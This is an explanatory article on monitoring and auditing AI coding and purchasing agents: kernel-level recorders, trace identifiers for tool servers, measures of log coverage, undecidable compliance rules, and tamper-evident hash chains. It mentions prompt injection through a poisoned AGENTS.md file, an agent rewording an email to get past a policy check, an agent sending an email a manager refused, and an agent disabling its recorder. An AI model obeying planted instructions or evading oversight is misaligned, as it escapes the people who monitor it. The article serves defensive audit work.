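Labels can spread too far. If a coding agent reads a configuration file that an earlier session wrote, everything it does afterwards could inherit the earlier session's label. AgentLoupe limits this by giving each independent prompt a new label and recording a cross-reference to the old one. Even a correct label doesn't prove that the data influenced a process, because a process may open a file and ignore its contents.

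Bao and colleagues ran three tasks similar to those in the AgentSight study, five times each, and measured AgentSight on the same machine.

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without label passing | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling source code | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's mean overhead is again 2.9 per cent, though the figures for individual tasks differ from those of Zheng and colleagues. AgentLoupe's mean overhead is 6.7 per cent. During compilation, almost all of AgentLoupe's overhead comes from passing labels, because a compiler starts many processes and opens many files.

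Two case studies tested the links. For the cron attack, AgentLoupe collected 165 log entries over five model interactions and traced the outgoing connection back to the interaction that produced the script. In the other, one session wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. A later session read the file and, in response to an ordinary request, ran the attacker's command. AgentLoupe collected 126 log entries and linked the two sessions through the file.

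Bao and colleagues state that AgentSight could not have made either link. This follows from AgentSight's design, but they leave a side-by-side test of such cases to future work. They have no figures yet for how often AgentLoupe attaches a label wrongly or fails to attach one.

Agent-Warden uses a similar method for processes and files, without reading model traffic. Cui and colleagues compared it with Langfuse, a platform that records traces from inside an application. In the test task, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script later read the file and wrote to its own log. The Langfuse trace contained the model calls but had no link to the monitoring script. Agent-Warden recorded the whole chain from the agent's script to the monitoring script, but no prompts or model calls. It recorded all the expected links in all 120 runs, across two kinds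 of processor and two ways of storing the labels. Every run used the same prepared task, so the runs show that the result is repeatable, but not how Agent-Warden would perform on an unfamiliar task.

### System recorders miss events too

A kernel recorder logs only the kinds of system call that its developers chose. Agent-Warden covers processes and ordinary files but not network connections, so in the purchasing example it would record the script and any files it touched but miss both of the script's network requests. It also misses file access through memory mapping and io_uring, which let a program read and write data without the usual calls. Its file labels disappear when the machine restarts, or when the kernel runs short of memory and discards its working record of the file.

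Recorders also lose events they are supposed to capture. *WOOTdroid* (Althaus, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Android phones, with ordinary apps instead of AI agents. The researchers ran two system-call recorders at the same time: ftrace, a general-purpose Linux tool, and WDSys, their own tool built on eBPF. A test program sent each of 100 popular apps 1,000 random inputs, such as taps, at half-second intervals. The researchers then converted both logs to a common format and matched the events by process, type of call and arguments.

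| Captured by | Average share of all events that either recorder captured |
|---|---|
| Both recorders | 57.98% |
| WDSys only | 37.75% |
| ftrace only | 4.27% |

WDSys therefore captured 95.73 per cent of all the events that either recorder captured, and ftrace captured 62.25 per cent, a difference of 33.48 percentage points. WDSys captured about 54 per cent more events than ftrace.

Althaus and colleagues blame lost events on the way ftrace stores them. The kernel writes events to a fixed-size buffer, which another program empties. If events arrive faster than that program can read them, new entries overwrite old ones without warning. An agent compiling a large project could produce such a burst, and the record of an important connection might be lost.

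WDSys missed events as well, since ftrace recorded some that WDSys did not. The 95.73 per cent for WDSys also leaves out any events that both recorders lost, because those appear in neither log. The matching adds some uncertainty in the other direction. The logs have no shared identifiers, so if the matching failed for an event that both had captured, the event would count as unique to each.

A captured event may also contain little information about the action. On Android, an app sends text messages through the system's messaging service, and a system-call log shows only a generic call with a block of binary data. Althaus and colleagues had to extract a table of method names and argument types from the phone to decode the number and the text. System-call logs of agents have a similar limit, since a "connect" entry gives a network address but not what the program sent there.

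Kernel recording depends on the kernel being trustworthy. Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries at which they record "tamper-proof", but Cui and colleagues state the necessary assumption that neither an attacker nor a compromised agent controls the kernel. An agent with full administrator rights could stop the recorder, so the agent should run under an account without those rights, and the recorder should send its log to another machine.

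### Passing a trace identifier to a tool server

Kernel probes on the user's machine can record a connection to a remote tool server, but not what the server does with the request. The server has to log that itself, and a reviewer needs a way to match the server's log to the agent's run.

Context propagation provides it by passing trace identifiers from one program to the next. *Backstitch* (2026) explains that ordinary services pass the identifier in the request's headers or metadata. For MCP servers, Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) reserves a place for it in "_meta", a part of each message for information about the request. The purchasing agent's database query could look like this, with the identifier taken from the specification's example.

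```
method       tools/call
name         query_orders
arguments    {"supplier": "4471"}
_meta        {"traceparent":
              "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"}
```

The value has four parts. "00" is the version of the format, the next 32 characters identify the trace, and the following 16 identify the harness's span for this call. The final "01" means that the sender is recording the trace. The server can then record the harness's span as the parent of its own.

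Joining the harness's log with the server's log shows more than either does alone. For example, the harness's entry might show that the agent requested all orders from supplier 4471 and received 12 rows, while the server's entry might show that the database returned 300 rows and the server cut them to 12. A reviewer with only the harness's entry could wrongly conclude that the supplier had 12 orders.

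Sending the identifier is optional, and Langfuse notes that Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients and servers produce separate traces by default. Both sides also have to use the same field name, so MCP standardised it. If one developer used "io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent" and another used "traceparent", the traces would not join.

Support in common software is recent and uneven. *Flama* (2026), a Python framework, reads the identifier from "_meta" and makes it available to each tool's code, which can pass it on to other services. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, adds the identifier to outgoing tool calls. It has to modify the internals of version 1 of the standard Python package for MCP to read the identifier on the server side, but version 2 passes the identifier on without such changes.

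According to Anthropic's documentation, when a developer turns tracing on, Claude Code sends the identifier with HTTP requests to MCP servers and puts it in an environment variable called TRACEPARENT for every shell command. Anthropic describes the HTTP version as a header, so a developer should check that a server which looks only in "_meta" receives it. The supplier-check script could use the environment variable only if its author had added code to read it and produce spans. Claude Code does not pass its telemetry settings to the commands it runs, so the script would also need to be told separately where to send those spans.

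The identifier can get lost between programs. tianpan.co's blog post *The traceparent header your gateway dropped between LLM call and tool execution* describes gateways that strip unfamiliar headers and developers who forget to copy the identifier into queued messages. The receiving program then starts a new trace, so one run becomes several unconnected trees. The post suggests counting the root spans in each session. Each turn should have one, so four or eight indicate that programs are dropping the identifier.

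Spans can also disappear after a program has recorded them. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude Code, the program sends traces every five seconds by default. If the receiving service is unreachable, Claude Code drops the data and continues without reporting an error to the application. If someone kills the process, any unsent data is lost. A server's span may then refer to a parent that isn't in the trace, so a reviewer can at least see that an entry is missing.

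A matching identifier doesn't authenticate the server, because any program that receives the identifier can add spans to the trace, including false ones. Model Context Protocol also warns that self-reported client and server names are unverified and unsuitable for security decisions. The tool server's log is a second record of the call, but its value depends on who runs the server.

### Why the chain normally ends at the provider

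As a remote service, the provider could in principle accept a trace identifier and return its own spans. According to tianpan.co, Anthropic and OpenAI don't take part in their customers' traces, and the model call should appear as a span with no child spans. The response includes a request identifier, but it doesn't give the customer access to the provider's logs.

Claude Code is a partial exception. According to Anthropic, when tracing is on and Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic's API, it sends its trace identifier with each model request. Anthropic's servers return the identifier of their own trace, which Claude Code stores as a link. By default, Claude Code doesn't send its identifier through a proxy, and it never sends it to third-party providers.

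Such a link makes it possible to match the two traces, but doesn't add the provider's spans to the customer's log. A reviewer learns about a hidden step only if Anthropic recorded it and discloses the record. The link could still help in a dispute, because it identifies the server-side trace the customer is asking for.

### The purchasing example with more recorders

Suppose the company installs a recorder like AgentSight on the machine that runs the purchasing agent, and its tool server accepts trace identifiers. Two parts of the earlier trace would grow as follows.

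```
id  operation                              parent  recorder
04  query database                         02      harness
12    run query on order database          04      tool server
06  run shell script                       05      harness
13    start check_supplier.sh              06      kernel
14      connect to company register        13      kernel
15      connect to credit-rating service   13      kernel
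```

The trace now includes both of the script's network requests, which raises the number of recorded actions from seven to nine out of ten. Entry 12 adds the server's record of the query, but it doesn't raise the count because the harness had already recorded that query.

The kernel recorder would log network addresses, and someone would have to match them to the register and the credit-rating service. The recorder might also capture what the script sent and received, if the script used an encryption library with a probe attached. Without that content, a reviewer could confirm that the script contacted the credit-rating service before the agent wrote its email, but not what rating the script received.

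Placing entry 13 under entry 06 requires matching a process to a line in the harness's log. If the agent ran the same script twice at once, the two processes would have the same name and arguments, and the recorder could mix them up. A harness can prevent this by logging the process number and start time of every command. The start time is necessary because Linux reuses process numbers.

Only the harness records the user's approval of the email. A kernel recorder could log that the harness received input at that moment, but not that the input meant "approve".

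The tenth action, the provider's fetch of a news page, is still missing. No process on the company's machine made the fetch, so there was no system call to record, and the company's network carried only the exchange with the provider. The probe at the encryption library copied a response that contained no record of the fetch. A kernel recorder on the provider's server could have logged it, but only the provider can install one there.

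The company could avoid the problem in future runs by replacing the provider's web search with a client-run search tool. The harness would then fetch each page itself, and both the harness and the kernel recorder could log the fetch. But the company would have to operate the tool, pay for a search service, and expose its own machine to whatever the pages contained.

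## What can be concluded from an incomplete record

Even with the extra recorders, the purchasing agent's trace lacks one action, and in a real run nobody would know how many were missing. A reviewer may still have to decide whether the agent followed its rules. An incomplete record can be enough to decide this for some rules but not others, depending on which actions the recorders could have missed.

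### One trace, many possible runs

Recording works like deletion. Let s be the full sequence of actions in a run, and P(s) the sequence that remains after every unobserved action drops out. With the ten actions of the purchasing example numbered as before, the harness's log gives:

```
s      1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10
P(s)   1  2  3        6  7     9  10
```

The reviewer has the trace P(s) and wants to know about the run s, but other runs would leave the same trace. The shell script might have contacted nobody, or one of the supplier's competitors, and the provider might have opened no pages or twenty. A question is decidable from a trace if its answer is the same for every run that could have produced the trace, and undecidable otherwise.

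In every run that fits this trace, the user approved the email before it was sent, so we can conclude that a person approved it. Some of those runs include fetching a news page and others don't, so we can't tell from the trace whether the page was fetched. Both conclusions assume that the entries are true and that nobody altered them afterwards.

Incomplete traces were a problem before AI agents. Deransart, in *On using Tracer Driver for External Dynamic Process Observation*, defines a full trace as one that contains everything an observer might want to know about a program's execution, and notes that real traces only approximate it. Most traces save space by listing changes instead of repeating the program's whole state. A reader who knows the starting state and every change can work out each later state, but one missing change can make the states after it uncertain. Deransart's remedy is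 to request a fresh copy of the full state from the program. A harness operator can do this with its own program, but if the provider shortens the conversation on its servers, the operator can no longer work out what input the model receives and has no general way to request a copy.

#### Better reasoning doesn't help

If two runs leave the same trace but only one obeyed a rule, a deterministic judge that sees only the trace must give both the same verdict, so it is wrong about at least one. *Beyond Corrected Memory* proves this for logs of multi-agent systems. A judge that guesses at random does no better on average, because raising its chance of a correct verdict on one run lowers its chance on the other by the same amount.

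The study also tested how easily such pairs arise. Its researchers built 450 pairs of runs from three benchmarks, and human annotators found that in 398 pairs one run complied and the other did not. In one pair, both runs repaired a server's encryption settings, but a later rollback undid the repair in one of them. The two runs look the same in a log that keeps only the repair.

The researchers removed one of five kinds of evidence from each pair:

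| Evidence removed | Pairs that became identical |
|---|---|
| Whether an agent received a message | 69 of 80 |
| Whether an action depended on earlier information | 65 of 79 |
| Whether the actor had authority | 68 of 81 |
| Whether the agent could still use an older version | 57 of 76 |
| Whether a repair still held at the deadline | 69 of 82 |
| Total | 328 of 398 |

Only four pairs had been identical before the removal, and restoring the evidence made 321 of the 328 distinguishable again. The researchers removed evidence that they expected to matter, so the 82 per cent total doesn't estimate how often ordinary logs fail. In a separate sample of 360 unaltered logs, annotators could not reach a verdict on 29, or 8 per cent. That figure depends on the duties they checked and on the sources of the logs, one of which contained only failed tasks.

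#### Knowledge that rules out possible runs

Reviewers usually know something about the system as well as the trace, and this knowledge can rule out some of the possible runs. For example, when Anthropic pauses a turn to wait for a client-run tool, its rules mean that a page fetch without a result has not run yet.

*Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to business procedures. Its method takes a log and a model listing every acceptable way to carry out the procedure. It looks for missing steps that would turn the log into an acceptable execution, and returns one of three verdicts.

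- **Strong compliance:** the log already matches an acceptable execution.
- **Conditional compliance:** the log matches if certain unrecorded steps took place.
- **Non-compliance:** no set of missing steps would make the log acceptable.

The main example is a simplified procedure for obtaining an Italian residence permit. Some applicants must obtain and present an identity certificate, while others fill in documents for an official to check. A log that contains the arrival, the certificate and the permit is conditionally compliant, because the applicant may have presented the certificate without anyone logging it. A log that contains both the certificate and the document check is non-compliant whatever else is missing, because those steps belong to alternative routes.

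Conditional compliance is a weak verdict. It means that an innocent explanation exists, but the applicant may also have skipped the missing step.

The method becomes more informative if someone states in advance whether each step is always, possibly or never observable. A missing step counts against compliance if the system always logs that step, but not if the system never logs it. Chesani and colleagues tested this on a university's admission procedure with 29 activities. Without information about observability, a 15-event log fitted 36 complete executions, and finding them all took about 3.8 hours. With observability specified for about half the activities, a 15-event log fitted one execution, which the program found in about a second.

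A developer can label an agent's actions in the same way. In the purchasing example, the harness always logs the user's approval and never logs a page fetch that the provider doesn't report. But an agent rarely has a short list of acceptable action sequences. It chooses its next step from whatever its tools allow, and a shell command can do almost anything. Most incomplete agent logs will therefore be consistent with both acceptable and unacceptable sequences, unless the developer restricts the tools.

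### Measuring how complete a record is

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines separate measures for missing actions, missing details and missing phases. It counts only actions that could matter to a rule, such as tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and external requests. The ten actions in the purchasing example fit this definition because they leave out requests to the model.

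Coverage is the share of these actions about which the record contains at least one detail. Fidelity is the share of required details that the record contains, averaged over the recorded actions only:

```
coverage = recorded actions / actions that took place

fidelity = average over recorded actions of
           (required details recorded / required details)
```

Suppose each action in the purchasing example has three required details: who performed it, what they were asked to do, and what the result was. Coverage is 7/10, as before. Five of the seven entries have all three details. The entries for the two web searches lack the result, so each has two of the three. Fidelity is (5 × 1 + 2 × ⅔) / 7 = 19/21, or about 90 per cent.

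A system recorder adds the script's two network requests and raises coverage to 9/10. If it logs the process and the address but not the reply, each new entry also has two of the three details.

| | Harness only | Harness and system recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 7/10 | 9/10 |
| Fidelity | 19/21 (90%) | 23/27 (85%) |
| Details recorded, out of all 30 | 19 (63%) | 23 (77%) |

The second record contains everything in the first and more, yet its fidelity is lower, because actions with no entry don't count towards fidelity. A company that optimised its logs only for fidelity could raise its score by deleting the entries for poorly recorded actions. Nian and colleagues point out that, conversely, a log can contain every action, and so have full coverage, while recording little more than that some tool ran.

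#### The missing denominator

A reviewer who has only the harness's trace, without the list of all ten actions, sees seven entries for seven actions, so coverage appears to be 7/7. After the company installs the system recorder, it appears to be 9/9.

Researchers can measure real coverage in a test environment where they control every service and know what happened. In ordinary use, a second recorder can reveal some of what the first missed, as in the Android study by Althaus and colleagues.

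Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping, and the same formula gives a rough estimate of the events that both Android recorders missed. It multiplies the percentages that each recorder captured alone and divides the product by the percentage that both captured:

37.75 × 4.27 / 57.98 ≈ 2.8

About 2.8 events would then be missing for every 100 in the combined log. The formula assumes that the recorders miss events independently. If a burst of activity overloaded both at once, the true number would be higher. The estimate also covers only events that both recorders could capture, so a reviewer could not use two recorders on the company's machine to estimate how many pages the provider opened.

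#### Missing phases

Lifecycle coverage is the share of a run's phases that the record shows. A phase is an unbroken series of actions of the same kind, such as research, approval or a retry after a failure. The purchasing run could have five phases: internal research, the supplier check, web research, approval and sending. The harness's trace has at least one action from each, so lifecycle coverage is 5/5 even though three actions are missing.

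The measure becomes useful when a whole phase is missing from the record. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocked an agent's first email. The agent changed the text and tried again, and a person approved the second version. If the purchasing agent had done this and its harness had logged neither the blocked attempt nor the rewrite, the record would show five of the seven phases. A reviewer could confirm the approval but could not tell whether the agent had corrected a mistake or reworded the email to get past the check.

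A missing phase reduces lifecycle coverage by the same amount whether it lasts one step or a thousand, so Nian and colleagues also add up the length of all unobserved phases, in steps or in time. They acknowledge that neither figure helps a reviewer tell an unrecorded phase from one that never happened. They suggest that a harness could record the start and end of every phase, but leave this as an open problem.

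### Rules that the record cannot decide

Nian and colleagues check a record against structural rules, which a program can apply mechanically, such as "the user must approve this tool before it runs." A rule like "the agent must not reveal anything that could identify the customer" is not structural, because applying it requires interpretation. Each structural rule gets one of three verdicts: complied, violated or undecidable.

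They then state that a rule is undecidable if it requires a certain field and none of the entries that could help to decide the rule contains that field. For example, if a harness records that it asked the user for permission but never records the answer, any rule that requires the user's consent is undecidable for emails, payments and deletions alike, however many events the log contains.

Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definition, which treats a rule as decidable only if the record contains every required field. A reviewer who knew that the harness never sends an email without consent could infer the answer without a complete record. But that inference would depend on the harness's code working correctly in that run, and the record would not show whether it did. Even a record with every required field does not guarantee a correct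 verdict, because it may lack a relevant action.

The table applies four possible rules to the purchasing example.

| Rule | Harness only | Harness and system recorder |
|---|---|---|
| A named person approves the summary email before the agent sends it | Complied | Complied |
| The agent reads the contract before it sends the email | Complied | Complied |
| No program that the agent starts contacts a credit-rating service | Undecidable | Violated |
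| The provider opens no page outside an approved list | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Adding the recorder raises the share of decidable rules from two in four to three in four. It also reveals a violation in a run that had appeared clean, so a company that improves its logging should expect to find more violations even if its agents behave as before.

#### Two mistaken inferences

A recorded event is usually enough to show whether a rule was followed, but the absence of an event from the record is enough only if the recorder would have captured the event had it happened.

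| | Event recorded | Event not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Rule forbids the event | Violated | Undecidable, unless recording was complete |
| Rule requires the event | Complied | Undecidable, unless recording was complete |

To check whether a rule was followed, a record has to be complete only for the kind of event the rule concerns, and only for the period when that event could have happened. A log that contains every email but no network connections can still be used to check a rule about emails.

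A common mistake is to treat the absence of a forbidden event as proof of compliance. A reviewer who sees only the harness's trace might conclude that the script never contacted the credit-rating service, although it did.

Software can also treat missing evidence as a sign that nothing went wrong, even when it has the option to abstain. *Beyond Corrected Memory* presents CAVERT, a program that uses language models to extract evidence from a log and fixed rules to reach a verdict, which can be "undetermined" when the evidence is insufficient. In one test, the researchers removed delivery confirmations and other evidence from 180 logs and then reassessed the correct verdicts. The correct verdict was "undetermined" for 76 of these logs, but CAVERT returned "no violation" for 25 of those 76.

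A missing approval does not prove a violation. A manager may have approved an email by telephone, or the harness may have recorded the request for approval but not the answer. The reviewer can establish a violation only by showing that an approval would have left an entry in the record.

*Beyond Corrected Memory* gives the example of an agent that places an order after learning that someone has withdrawn the approval for it. The agent then has a duty to cancel the order by a deadline. If the record shows a successful cancellation that remained in force until the deadline, the agent fulfilled the duty, and gaps elsewhere in the record don't matter. A recorded cancellation may not be enough on its own, since a later event could have reversed it. If the record shows no cancellation, the reviewer needs evidence that the recorder covered every route by which the agent could have cancelled and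 kept running until the deadline. Without that evidence, the verdict is "undetermined".

#### Rules about a whole run

Totals are especially sensitive to missing events. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90 in one day. Each is within the single-purchase limit, but the $270 total breaks the daily limit.

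If the record lacks one of the purchases, the total is $180 and the day appears compliant. The recorded total is only a minimum, so a total above $250 would prove a violation even if purchases were missing, but a total of $180 proves compliance only if the record is complete. The company could check for missing purchases against its card statement, which comes from a different source.

Missing details can hide a violation in a similar way. In another example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurance application with three or more exceptions must go to a senior reviewer. The application starts with four. Successive steps correct an address, merge a duplicate claim and dismiss a small discrepancy, and the step that assigns the reviewer receives a count of one. In a log that contains only this final count, the rule appears to have been applied correctly. To find the problem, an auditor needs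 a record of the original four exceptions and why each of the three was removed. The examples are constructed, and Kurady and colleagues don't use them to estimate how often real agents break rules this way.

### Signs that something is missing

A record can contain evidence of its own gaps if its designers plan for it.

#### Sequence numbers

The simplest way to detect missing events is to number them. In Deransart's traces, the number increases by one with each event, so a jump from 41 to 43 shows that event 42 is missing. This works well for entries lost to a full buffer or a failed upload, provided the program numbered them before they were lost.

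An action that never received a number leaves no gap in the numbering. The entries in the purchasing agent's trace run from 01 to 11 without a gap, although three actions are missing. Losing entries from the end also leaves no gap, so a log that stops at entry 10 looks complete to a reader who doesn't expect an eleventh. A closing entry with the total number of events would let the reader detect this second kind of loss.

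#### A decision and an outcome for every call

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness with a stricter rule for tool calls. For every attempted call, the log should contain a decision to allow it, refuse it or ask the user. If the tool runs, a start entry must follow, then an outcome entry recording success or failure. A refused or cancelled call must also have an outcome entry, marked as cancelled.

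Under this rule, an incomplete set of entries is itself informative.

| Entries for one call | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Decision, start and outcome | The tool ran and then finished or failed |
| Refusal and cancelled outcome | The harness didn't run the tool |
| Decision and start, no outcome | The harness stopped during the call, or the log lost the outcome |
| Start and outcome, no decision | The log lost the decision, or the call bypassed the permission check |

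In an ordinary log, a refused call may leave no entry, so a reviewer can't tell it from a call the model never requested. Agentao's rule separates the two cases.

The pseudocode Jin and colleagues publish is less strict than the rule. If the model requests a tool that doesn't exist or supplies malformed arguments, the harness returns an error to the model before logging any decision. When the harness asks the user, the pseudocode logs the decision to ask but not the answer. The program may do more than its pseudocode, but Jin and colleagues report no measurements, so it is unknown how often Agentao's logs satisfy the rule.

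#### A call without a result

In Jarmak's support-ticket case, the agent's process died before storing the result of a dispatched call. In a log that follows Agentao's rule, the call would have a decision and a start but no outcome.

At least three different runs could have produced these entries. The request may never have left the machine, the service may have rejected it, or the service may have created the ticket but replied too late. The log shows exactly where the uncertainty is, but we can't tell from it whether the ticket exists.

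Jarmak warns against guessing whether the call succeeded. If the agent assumes it did, the customer may never get a ticket. If the agent assumes it failed and tries again, the customer may get two. In a demonstration, Jarmak stopped a program after it had requested a merge of code changes but before it had recorded the result. A simple version requested the merge again after restarting and reported success. A more careful version requested the merge once, asked a person to check, and marked the run as failed, which looks worse but is more accurate.

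The agent can query the ticket service instead of guessing from the harness's log whether the call created a ticket. This works best if the original call carried a unique key that the service stored with the ticket. The agent can then search for the key or repeat the call with it. If the service supports such keys, the repeated call will return the existing ticket instead of creating another.

#### Capture manifests

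Sequence numbers and outcome entries help to find lost entries, while the capture manifest in *Beyond Corrected Memory* describes what the recorder could record. It lists the channels, any truncation, the adapter version, the point where recording ended and the location of the raw log. A reviewer uses it to decide which negative findings the record supports.

A manifest for the purchasing agent could look like this. The layout is invented.

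```
channel                          state
tool calls run by the harness    complete
user approvals                   complete
connections opened by scripts    not recorded
searches run by the provider     calls only, no results
pages opened by the provider     unknown
log truncated                    no
recording ended                  after the final message
```

With this manifest, a reviewer can conclude that the agent didn't send a second email with its email tool, because the harness records all such calls. But the reviewer can't rule out a second email entirely, because the shell script could have sent one over an unrecorded connection.

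*Beyond Corrected Memory* sets several conditions for concluding that something didn't happen. The channels must be complete, the order of events must be reliable, and the record must show which actions depended on which and what each agent could see at the time. The deadline must also be known, and recording must have continued until then. If any of these conditions fails, the absence of an event from the record proves nothing. When it isn't known whether a condition holds, the absence may or may not be evidence, and the record can't settle which.

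The reviewer, or the program replacing the reviewer, must also have searched the whole log. In one constructed example in *Beyond Corrected Memory*, an agent approves a supplier based on an unverified assumption. CAVERT reports a violation after a complete search finds no correction before the deadline. When the researchers change the number of completed pages in the search record to zero, the verdict becomes "undetermined", although the log is the same.

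Manifests can also be wrong. If a recorder had relied on the Codex hook that never ran in the tests by Li and colleagues, a manifest based on the recorder's configuration would have listed tool calls as complete while the log contained none. It is safer to perform a known action on each channel at the start and end of a run, and mark the channel as complete only if both actions appear in the log. This check would have caught the Codex fault, though it can miss a failure that starts and ends between the two actions.

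#### Events that never reached the recorder

None of these methods can detect the missing page fetch. Suppose two runs gave the same answer, and the only difference was that in one the provider opened a news page and didn't report it. The harness received the same data in both runs, so it gave its entries the same numbers, wrote the same decisions and outcomes, and produced the same manifest. Any check that uses only this material must give the same result for both.

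The manifest is still useful, because a reviewer who sees "unknown" knows not to conclude that the provider opened no pages. But this entry is the same for every run with that provider, whether or not the provider opened a page. To learn which of the two runs took place, the reviewer needs another source, such as the provider's log or the news site's visitor records.

### Recovering authorship without logs

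Sometimes the log is gone and only the agents' final text remains, for example as a copy in an email or a ticketing system. According to Nian and colleagues, no later analysis can recover a detail that was missing from every log entry and left no sign in the surviving content. But content can preserve some information, and one method deliberately embeds information in it.

Implicit execution tracing applies to systems in which several agents contribute to one text. As each agent writes, the system slightly changes the agent's word probabilities according to that agent's secret key. The changes resemble a watermark. An auditor who has the keys can later move a window along the text, compute a score for each key, and look for the points where the best match changes from one agent to another.

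*Auditable Agents* reports results for systems of four to six agents that worked in a chain, around a central agent or in a tree.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tokens attributed to the right agent | 81.8–86.7% |
| Overlap between recovered and true segments | 0.814–0.843 |
| Similarity of the recovered order of contributions | 0.912–0.949 |
| Attribution to the right agent after removal of all agent identifiers | 21.5–24.5% |
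| Same test, other methods | 0–4.2% |

A perfect match would score 1 for both overlap and similarity. The last two rows come from a harder test and are difficult to interpret. Choosing one of four to six agents at random would be right in 17 to 25 per cent of cases, so a simple accuracy of 21.5 to 24.5 per cent would be close to guessing. But the other methods scored well below that, which suggests that this test used a stricter measure than the share of correct choices. Some of the researchers behind *Auditable Agents* also developed the method, and they acknowledge that independent tests would strengthen their case. They haven't tested it against someone trying to remove the signal.

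The system must also add the signal while it generates the text, which requires control over how the model chooses its words. A company that uses a closed model through a provider's interface would normally need the provider's help. Nobody can add the signal to text that has already been written.

The auditor recovers who wrote each passage and the order in which the passages appear. Nian and colleagues state that this doesn't reveal how the agents communicated and can't be used to check rules or repair an altered log. If several agents had written the purchasing email, the method might identify the one that wrote the sentence about the supplier's troubles, but not the page where that agent had read about them.

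## What makes a trace usable as an audit record

The conclusions a reviewer could draw from the purchasing agent's trace assumed that the entries were true and that nobody had altered them. The company's own staff may accept both assumptions, but a regulator, or a supplier in a dispute with the company, has no reason to. An audit record has to be complete and trustworthy enough for such a third party to check conduct against a rule.

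### Five questions for an auditor

Nian and colleagues start from a complaint. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. A defensible finding about that email has five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c its context, ν the verdict under a stated rule, r the responsible component or chain of components, and σ the protection of the record. An auditor would ask about each of these. The table applies the questions to the purchasing agent's record, including the entries from the system recorder.

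| Question | Part | What the purchasing record shows |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | s | The agent sent an email about the supplier. The provider's page fetch is missing. |
| In what context? | c | The agent checked the supplier first, and a person approved the email. The sources of the summary are unclear. |
| Did it break a rule? | ν | The script contacted a credit-rating service, which one of the rules forbade. |
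| Who was responsible? | r | The agent ran the script. The record doesn't name the script's author. |
| Can the evidence be trusted? | σ | Anyone with access to the log could have changed it. |

Low coverage and missing fields limit what an auditor can learn about actions, context and rules, but an auditor who knows all of that can still be unable to assign responsibility. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses a third-party add-on. The add-on calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. If the log contains only the second agent's call, the auditor can identify who made the call but not who started the task or why the add-on was involved.

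They measure this by the share of actions whose whole chain can be recovered and by the average length of the recovered chains. When many agents produce a result together, the auditor has to recover a network of who influenced whom instead of a chain.

Whether the evidence can be trusted affects every other answer, because even a complete and detailed log is of little use if its owner could have rewritten it.

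Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if its scores reach thresholds chosen for the deployment, but they don't say how to choose them. They also haven't carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. For now, their framework is more useful as a list of things to disclose than as a pass-or-fail test. They propose a short "Auditability Card" for these disclosures, with the five questions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing.

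### Hash chains and signatures

Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection for a log.

| Level | How it works | How someone could still change the log unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Ordinary file or database | Edit or delete any entry |
| 1: append-only | The storage system refuses deletions and reordering | Get around the storage system, for example as its administrator |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry includes a hash of the one before | Rewrite an entry and recompute all later hashes |
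| 3: signed | The recorder also signs entries or batches with a secret key | Obtain the key, rewrite the log and sign it again |

In a chain, the hash of entry n covers both its content and the previous hash, so it changes if either of them does:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

In this constructed example, a manager refuses an email and the agent sends it anyway. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

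```
entry  content                           previous  hash
1      10:05:02  approval requested      0000      7c1e
2      10:06:40  manager refuses         7c1e      b92a
3      10:06:41  email sent              b92a      3f08
```

Suppose somebody at the company later changes "refuses" to "approves" in entry 2. The altered entry's hash is e517, but entry 3 still lists b92a as the previous hash, so an auditor who recomputes the chain finds the break. The forger could replace b92a with e517 in entry 3, which would change entry 3's own hash from 3f08 to, say, 06dd and make the chain consistent again. An auditor could then detect the forgery only with an earlier copy of 3f08, the last hash of the original chain.

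With signed entries, a forger also needs the secret key, so the agent shouldn't have access to it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures without relying on the company's software. But if the company holds the secret key, it can still sign a false history. To address this, the company can regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, which doesn't need to see the entries.

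Deletion from the end of a log is a separate weakness. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across several organisations, includes a short test of a signed and chained log. The test detected forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or argument hash, but it missed the removal of the last entries because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. In the example above, deleting entry 3 leaves a valid chain in which the manager refuses the email and the agent appears to obey. A signed closing entry or a copy of the last hash held elsewhere would reveal the deletion.

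This kind of protection adds little delay. The design's identity, permission and signature checks took about 174 microseconds for a request with one tool call, or 0.02 per cent of a one-second model call. That figure comes from one laptop, and the checks were not tested under heavy load.

Few agent logs have any such protection. Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they surveyed. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), which presents a signing system for agents' tools, points out that OpenTelemetry traces have no hash chain or signatures, so anyone with access can change them without detection.

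That system also has both sides of an exchange sign the record, to settle disputes about who did what. In the purchasing example, the harness and the tool server could both sign an entry recording that the query returned 12 rows, so that neither could later convincingly claim a different number.

### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A signature proves that an entry has not changed since somebody with the key signed it. If the company signed every entry in the purchasing agent's trace, all the signatures would be valid and the provider's page fetch would still be missing. Any call that a faulty client dropped before it reached the log would be missing too.

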